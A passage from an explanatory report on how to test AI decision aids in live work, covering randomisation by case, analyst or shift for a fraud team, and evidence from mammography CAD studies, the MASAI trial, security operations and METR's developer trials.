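Team A became 10 seconds faster when it received the aid, but the teams without it also became 6 seconds faster as the holiday rush began, so the aid saved 4 seconds. Every team eventually gets the aid, so managers may accept this design more readily than one that withholds it from half their staff. The design also runs long enough to show whether the benefit grows with practice. But a few teams provide only a few independent comparisons, and the effect of a new manager in one team could be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

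### Randomising cases, analysts or shifts

Randomising by case gives the most precise result for the time spent. As each case opens, the software decides at random whether to display the aid. Each analyst works in both arms, and hard and easy cases balance out. But what analysts have learned about the model carries over to the cases without a score, as it does between the arms of a study. They may also think a missing score means something, for instance that the model's confidence was low, unless they have been told that scores are hidden at random.

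The shared queue causes another problem. Suppose 160 cases an hour reach the three invented analysts in the holiday rush, and an aid would cut their mean handling time from 66 to 54 seconds. The queueing formula given earlier for a team of three produces these waits:

| Cases with the aid | Mean handling time (s) | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 16 minutes |
| Half, at random | 60 | 2.4 minutes |
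| All | 54 | 1 minute |

If half the cases have the aid, the researchers would find no difference in waiting time between the arms, even though using it for every case would cut the wait from 16 minutes to one. If a long queue makes analysts careless, the study would also underestimate how much the aid improves accuracy, because the shorter queue helps both arms.

Assigning the aid to some analysts and not others lets each person develop settled habits, but both groups still take cases from the same queue. Aided analysts who work faster will take more of the cases, so the researchers need to compare the cases each analyst received. Separate queues would prevent this, but they lengthen waits and change the job.

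Randomising by shift captures the effect on the backlog because the whole team has the aid or does not. If one shift leaves a backlog for the next, the researchers can drop the first hour from the analysis or switch arms only after a quiet period. The price is a loss of precision, since all the cases in a shift share the same weather, staffing and waves of fraud. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

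Design effect = 1 + (cases per shift − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between shifts. At its normal rate, the invented team handles about 840 cases in a seven-hour shift, including 168 frauds. If every decision were independent, each arm would need three shifts to reach the 390 frauds required to detect a 10-point gain. An intraclass correlation of 0.01 among the frauds multiplies the required sample by 2.67 (the design effect), so each arm needs seven shifts. With a correlation of 0.05, each arm needs 22. The English trial of reading order used a similar design, randomising whole batches of mammograms.

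For the fraud team, randomising by shift seems best if the employer cares about staffing or deadlines. Randomising by case suits a narrower question, such as whether one explanation leads to better decisions than another when both take the same time to read.

### Consent and the risk of harm

In the studies by Gur and colleagues and by Soh and colleagues, ethics boards waived the need for consent from the women whose old mammograms the readers reviewed. In a live trial, however, the condition a case is assigned to can change what happens to someone. A hospital needs an ethics board to decide whether patients must agree, whether they can opt out, and what they should be told. A merchant may have no such board, but someone outside the project should still ask whether its customers would object.

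Analysts may find it hard to refuse to take part in a trial when their employer asks them, and they need to be told about confidentiality as clearly as they would be in a study. Concealing the experiment to keep their behaviour natural could damage trust in the aid long after the trial ends.

The researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop. Fraud losses are a slow warning sign because cardholders may take weeks to dispute a payment. A few seeded frauds in each arm would reveal a sharp fall in detection much sooner.

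### Computer-aided detection in practice

Computer-aided detection is an example of an aid that employers adopted before testing it in live work. In 2000, Warren Burhenne and others reported that the software marked 89 of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms but could see in hindsight. That figure, like a result from silent mode, was an upper limit on how many misses the software could prevent.

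Studies in which people used the marks were less encouraging. The trade magazine Patient Care describes a test by Stephen Taplin and others in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software, six months apart. Two-thirds of the women developed cancer within two years. Taplin said the results raised the question of whether the software could do harm.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which began using computer-aided detection during the study. Radiologists at those seven centres wrongly recalled 9.8% of healthy women before the change and 12.8% after it, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could easily be chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women hardly changed.

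The software and the images later improved, but in 2015 Lehman and colleagues still found no benefit in a study of 625,625 digital mammograms, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, though the estimate was imprecise.

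Neither study assigned the software at random, so centres that bought it may have differed from the rest in other ways. A randomised British trial compared one reader using the software with two readers working without it. NEJM Clinician reports that the two methods found similar numbers of cancers but that the single readers recalled more women. It adds that the result may not apply in the United States, where double reading is less common. The trial tested the software as a replacement for a second reader, while the American studies looked at adding it to a single reader.

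One explanation for the disappointing results is that most marks are wrong when cancer is rare. Software that marks 80% of cancers and puts two false marks on every woman's images produces five false marks for each correct one in a test set where half the women have cancer, but 500 in a clinic where 5 in 1,000 do. Radiologists who learn to ignore the marks gain nothing from them, while those who take each one seriously will recall more healthy women.

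### The MASAI trial

The strongest live evidence on newer AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

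In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University, which led the trial. The trial therefore tested a new way of organising the work as well as the AI's advice. The result cannot show how much of the effect came from the marks and how much from the sorting, but a screening programme that plans to adopt both can use it directly.

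The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer that screening did not detect and that appeared before the next screening round or within two years. The counts below come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
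| Share of all cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Telegraph India describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the counts are too small to establish a reduction. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the arms runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) more carefully calls the result "noninferior", which means that the data ruled out an increase larger than the margin the researchers had set.

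The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is firmer, but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the share from 74% to 78%. A later screening would probably have found some of these extra cancers, and treating them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many.

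Even so, the result is much better than the record of computer-aided detection would have suggested. Screening with AI found more cancers with almost no additional false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload. In the enriched Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists caught fewer cancers with AI. The two studies used different workflows, so the contrast does not prove that enrichment caused the earlier result. But anyone relying on the enriched study alone might have rejected AI for a programme in which it could find more cancers.

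Even a live trial tests an AI aid in only one place. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told reporters that India lacks Sweden's standardised equipment and organised national screening, and that an AI system would need to be validated there. England is testing AI in its own screening programme, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, launched in November, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

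### Security teams and software developers

Randomised trials in the live queues of fraud or security analysts appear to be rare, or at least rarely published. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) instead used records from live security operations. Organisations that adopted a generative AI tool resolved incidents about 30% faster on average. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells such a tool, and they acknowledged that they could not firmly conclude that the tool was the cause, because the organisations differed in other ways. For example, an organisation that buys an AI tool may be reorganising its security team at the same time.

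A 30% fall in resolution time would also not mean that analysts spent 30% less time on each incident, because resolution time includes waiting. In the invented fraud team's current queue, with 180 cases an hour and a utilisation of 0.90, a case takes an average of 201 seconds from arrival to decision. If handling time fell by only 10%, that average would fall by almost half, to about 105 seconds. A small saving in handling time can therefore shorten resolution time a great deal when a team is busy, but hardly at all when it is quiet. Resolution time also doesn't show whether analysts reached the right conclusion.

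Software development has produced better-controlled evidence. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is a good reason not to judge an aid by analysts' impressions of its speed.

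METR began a second trial later that year with newer tools, and explained in February 2026 why it no longer trusted the design. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and lower pay may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

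Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and none on the rest. The average saving is then 20%. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving falls to about 13%. Randomisation cannot correct this because developers choose which tasks to submit before it takes place.

A fraud team can avoid some of the problem, since analysts receive cases from a queue instead of choosing them. Analysts could still escalate difficult cases when the score is hidden, or swap shifts to keep it, so the researchers should log both and analyse every case in the arm to which it was randomly assigned. The trial is also easier to run before the aid becomes part of the job, because after a year of using the score, many analysts may no longer be willing to work without it. The team in the running example could start with a month in silent mode,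 then randomise shifts while planting a few cases in each arm.
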